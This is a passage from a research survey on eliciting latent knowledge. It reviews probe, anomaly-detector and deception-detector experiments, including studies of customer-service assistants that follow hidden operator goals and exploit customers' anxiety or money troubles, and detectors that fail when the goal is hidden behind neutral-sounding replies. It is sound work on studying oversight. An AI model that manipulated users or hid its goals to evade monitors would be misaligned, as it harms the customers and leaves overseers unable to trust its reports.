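In the main tests, the probes learned only from Alice's prompts. Since Alice is right, a probe could fit these cases either by reporting what the model knew or by predicting what it was about to say. The two give different answers only when Bob is in the prompt.

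Mallen and colleagues tested whether the probes had learned the true answers or Bob's wrong ones by measuring how much of a performance gap each probe recovered. A probe would recover 0 percent if it had learned Bob's wrong answers and 100 percent if it had learned the true answers from Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89 percent when trained on Alice's prompts and tested on Bob's.

In a harder test, the probes learned from the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and faced the hardest quarter of Bob's. A sum counted as hard if the smaller of its two numbers was large, for example. The bottom of the gap was an AUROC of 0.53, the top was 0.87, and the best method scored 0.79. It therefore recovered

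$$\frac{0.79-0.53}{0.87-0.53}\approx 0.76$$

of the gap, or 75 percent when calculated from the unrounded scores. The share ranged from 40 percent on science questions to 92 percent on the sentiment of reviews, leaving out two datasets on which the models had barely learned Bob's mistakes.

This is the most encouraging result from the early experiments, because the probes' outputs usually matched what the model knew even though the training cases allowed the other solution. Probes on the middle layers usually matched the truth, but those on later layers sometimes matched the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer on which a probe did nearly as well in training as on the best layer. A real overseer could apply this rule because it uses only training cases, but the researchers proposed it after seeing which layers generalised well.

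The results also depended on how the models learned Bob's mistakes. In most of the experiments, training adjusted only a small set of added weights. When training could change all the weights, the share that the best method recovered fell from 76 to 69 percent across the models compared. The knowledge may be harder to read when training has changed a model more thoroughly.

Methods that need no labels did worse. Two of them search for a direction in the model's internal state along which a statement and its negation get opposite answers. Each recovered 54 percent of the gap when it used Alice's easy questions. The shares fell to 15 and 36 percent when the methods used all the questions, although the ability to use unlabeled questions was their expected advantage. With one model, mixing ten or more prompt wordings reduced the shares for Alice's easy questions to about zero and 6 percent.

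### When the names change

Mallen and colleagues also tested whether a simple form of mechanistic anomaly detection could detect when a model was no longer answering truthfully. The detector learned the normal pattern of probe outputs from Alice's easy questions and measured how far each new case departed from it. The best versions had an AUROC of 0.95, meaning that 95 percent of the time they rated a random hard question for Bob as more unusual than a random hard question for Alice.

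A detector could have done this just by noticing the name "Bob". In a follow-up, EleutherAI, the research group where the study began, used many names for each way of answering. The trusted cases used four Alice-like names and the test cases used twelve others, so a detector that flagged every new name would also flag truthful answers.

The original method did significantly worse on this version. The best alternative that judged each case as it arrived scored 0.87 on average. Another method scored 0.94 by studying all the test cases together before judging any of them, but the vault's owner couldn't wait to do that if they needed to catch the first theft. These averages come from one model and leave out the two datasets on which the quirks were weak, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier 0.95.

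Results also varied widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. Some detectors were nearly perfect on most tasks, but every method struggled with the science questions and the reviews. In the science questions, the mix of answers changed along with the difficulty. More than 95 percent of the easy training answers were "true", and more than 95 percent of the hard test answers were "false". A detector could therefore mistake an unusual share of false answers for a change in how the model was answering.

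EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* reports that detection on tasks other than arithmetic was much worse with Llama 3.1 8B than with Mistral 7B, although both models had the same training. Llama still made Bob's mistakes, but its internal states for the two kinds of prompt were closer together than Mistral's. A detector that looks for unusual internal states may therefore miss a change in behaviour that barely alters them.

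### Easy questions, hard questions and distracting features

Canavan and colleagues argue that such tests can be too favourable, because the datasets rarely contain features that stand out more than the truth. Their 2026 experiments include easy-to-hard generalisation, which is close to the problem restricted ELK leaves open. They trained a probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it on tasks where an overseer might have no labels.

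One task was to pick out malicious sequences of computer commands. Most sequences that an overseer can collect will be harmless, so the researchers varied the share of harmless ones in the training set. When that share was 99 or 100 percent, none of the methods that learned from those sequences without true labels scored above 0.75. The number-comparison probe scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter one. With the smaller model, another method reached 0.75 when half the training sequences were malicious.

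The probe's score of 0.87 shows that a small set of reliable labels can help on a very different task. But the smaller model's result makes clear that this score can't tell us how far the probe would generalise in another model.

A separate experiment used political claims from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, each with one label for accuracy and another, unrelated label for political leaning. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's answers matched the leaning label better than the accuracy label. Nearly all the methods' answers still did when the prompt asked about accuracy, so a test that asked only about political leaning would have made these methods look reliable.

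The same thing happened with online comments. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, all but one method gave answers that matched the comment's toxicity about as well as its explicitness, or better. In the maths problems, superficial changes reduced accuracy less than a character's approval of a solution did. Extra punctuation changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 percentage points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the methods find whichever feature is most prominent inside the model.

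Combining many probes trained without labels sometimes helped, as did adding labelled easy cases to unlabelled hard ones, but neither remedy was reliable.

### A hidden goal that the detector had not met

A larger experiment tested detectors that read conversations instead of a model's internal state. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied customer-service assistants with secret instructions from the businesses that run them. In their example, an airline customer who is short of money asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. With no secret instruction, the assistant recommended the refund all 20 times. When the airline told it to promote the voucher, it used the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

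The researchers collected 619,600 replies from 15 models in 540 everyday situations. They trained detectors to tell whether a reply that pushed a customer towards an option exploited something the customer had revealed, such as anxiety or lack of money, and whether the push came from a secret instruction. The second question was needed because models sometimes push an option without such an instruction.

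The detectors were trained only on cases from nine open models whose instructions only stated the goal. In some test cases, the instructions also told the assistant to hide the goal and sound like a neutral adviser. Other test cases came from six closed models. The table gives the detectors' AUROC in each condition.

| Test cases | Did the reply exploit the customer? | Did the push come from an instruction? |
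|---|---|---|
| Same models, stated goal, as in training | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Same models, reward for success | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| New models, stated goal | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Same models, hidden goal | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| New models, hidden goal | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Same models, hidden by sounding like a caring friend | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Same models, hidden by giving only plain facts | 0.91 | 0.48 |

Both scores changed little on new models. Hiding the goal barely affected the detection of exploitation, but it made the source of the push hard or impossible to detect unless the assistant wrote like a caring friend. An overseer who had tested only new models and rewards would have had little warning of this failure.

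Simple counts of words and word pairs already did well on the second question when the goal was stated, so the detectors may have learned only to recognize pushy replies. That works only while assistants have no reason to sound neutral. A theft with the fast screen defeats a reporter in a similar way, because it removes the signs that accompanied every theft in the training cases.

Detectors were worse at recognizing exploitation when the customer's situation was absent from their training data. Customers in the study were anxious, short of money, unfamiliar with the subject or without anyone to consult. Detectors trained on three of these situations and tested on the fourth scored 0.73, compared with 0.84 for detectors trained on an equally large set that covered all four.

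Adding the missing cases to training worked well. Detectors trained on replies with hidden goals scored 0.96 on new replies of that kind. Training on a mixture of instruction styles that included hidden goals raised the score on new models from 0.53 to 0.84 and lowered scores on the other styles by less than 2 points. When the researchers removed the hidden goals from that mixture, the score for the original models was only 0.60. But a different mixture, in which assistants hid their goals by sounding like a friend or giving plain facts, raised it to 0.82 without any examples of the neutral-adviser style.

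The researchers labeled these cases using their knowledge of the instructions, just as a trusted operator can label a staged theft that would fool everyone else. People reading the conversations could not have supplied good training labels. Two people judged 50 of the replies from the hidden-goal condition and were right 56 and 66 percent of the time. The detector trained on stated goals was right 58 percent of the time.

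Jiang and colleagues gave the detectors only text, so the experiments didn't test whether the detectors reported anything an assistant knew. The results are evidence about how classifiers generalise from their training cases, which is only one part of ELK.

### Do probes for truth transfer?

In recent work, truth probes, which read a model's internal state, have transferred well in some cases and badly in others. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes probes trained on simple factual statements. Probes on the fourth layer of the network and later were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind, but those on layers 4 to 10 scored about 0 on negated versions of the statements.

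A score of 0 is stranger than a score of 0.5, because the probe still separates true statements from false ones but labels every pair the wrong way round. That would happen if it detected whether the things in a sentence belong together. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both pair a city with its own country, but only the first is true. If no training sentence contains "not", a probe for matching pairs has the same error rate in training as a probe for truth. Probes on the middle layers handled negation well, so in this case the better reporter existed, and the choice of layer determined which reporter the researchers got.

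*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compares a wider range of statements in a 70-billion-parameter model. Every probe scored above 0.95 on the kind of data it was trained on. Probes for five types of truth also worked well on one another's data, but they worked on only some tests of lying. Probes trained on sycophantic lies failed on the five types of truth, and a probe trained on another kind of lie scored only about 0.28.

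Probes transferred much better between sycophancy and the five types of truth in base models, before the training that turns them into chatbots. That training seems to make models represent sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods. A probe that works on one version of a model may therefore need retesting after further training, even if the inputs haven't changed.

In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), probes for detecting correct medical answers mostly still worked when the formality of the language changed. They did worse on negated statements and on questions from a different collection. Changing the collection did more harm than changing the style or the medical specialty. The probes had trouble even when moved from one collection of exam questions to another, though an overseer might easily have treated the two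 as the same distribution.

*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) reviews earlier work and lists similar weaknesses, such as poor transfer to new data and sensitivity to paraphrases and typing errors. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), probes for Google's models struggled with long inputs and multi-turn conversations. Models may still have a general representation of truth, since a failed probe may have found the wrong feature when a better one was available.

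### Probes for deception

Deception varies, which makes it hard to choose the training cases. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) began with a standard method that trains a probe on a pair of contrasting instructions, such as one to be honest and one to deceive. The choice of instructions accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the probes' performance. Using the best single probe for every kind of deception improved the AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each kind could have improved it by 0.108.

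The researchers got the larger figure by picking each probe after seeing the results. Tests on artificial data suggest that an overseer who knew the kind of deception in advance could achieve a similar gain. The vault's owner might know to look for forged video, but an unfamiliar plan is a problem partly because nobody knows what kind of deception it might contain.

Researchers at Anthropic note that detectors in *Liars' Bench* (2025), a collection of different kinds of lies, failed to generalise from one kind to another. They suggest that poor transfer may result from training detectors on lies the model didn't produce itself, which could teach them the wrong features.

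A detector with a very high AUROC can still miss most deception. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested AI agents that used software tools under pressure to deceive. A probe for falsification, such as inventing results, had an AUROC of 0.979. When its threshold was set to give false alarms on 2 percent of neutral turns, it caught 57 percent of falsifications. With a false alarm rate of 1 percent, it caught only 19 percent.

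Suppose a detector with these rates checks 10,000 of the vault's plans, ten of which are thefts. At the first threshold, it flags about 200 harmless plans and catches five or six thefts. At the second, it flags about 100 harmless plans and catches two. An owner who can investigate only 100 plans would miss most of the thefts, even though its AUROC is close to perfect.

The same test also shows the difference between detecting deception and eliciting knowledge. The agents were versions of Google's Gemini, but the probe was applied to the internal state of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed a record of what the agents had done. The probe could detect signs of falsification in that record, but it could not have recovered information that Gemini had and left out.

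### Tests with an answer key

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the answers that a real overseer would lack, and some used those answers to design the tests. Roger and colleagues used the true labels to decide which techniques to feature in their paper. Canavan and colleagues chose the layer where one method did best on the original maths problems. For methods that learn without labels, they also chose which end of the scale meant "true" by checking which gave the higher AUROC. An overseer who guessed wrong would turn an AUROC of 0.8 into 0.2.

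Mallen and colleagues explain that they also had to use questions human experts could answer, because otherwise they could not have marked the answers. A sum with large numbers may be harder for a language model, but researchers can check it with a calculator, and both they and the model understand what it means. None of the tests includes tampering that depends on a fact about transistors that no person knows, or a predictor with no concept that corresponds to "diamond".

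Even a perfect score on these tests wouldn't prove that a reporter is honest. The tests can show that a probe does more than copy Bob, or more than predict three rigged measurements. But a reporter that simulates a person who knows everything the researchers know would also get every answer right. Exposing it would take a question that the model can answer and the researchers can't, and the researchers couldn't grade the answer.

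Most of the test cases also came from fixed collections, and nobody searched for those that a detector would miss. The vault's planner may favour such cases. Roger and colleagues acknowledge that they did not train an AI to evade their detectors. To make these tests more demanding, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, built a model that withholds what it knows and resists attempts to extract it.

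Canavan and colleagues warn that failures may go unnoticed in real use. Their example is a method for detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people would miss. Nobody could check its answers on the cases that matter, so its weakness might stay hidden until it caused a catastrophe.
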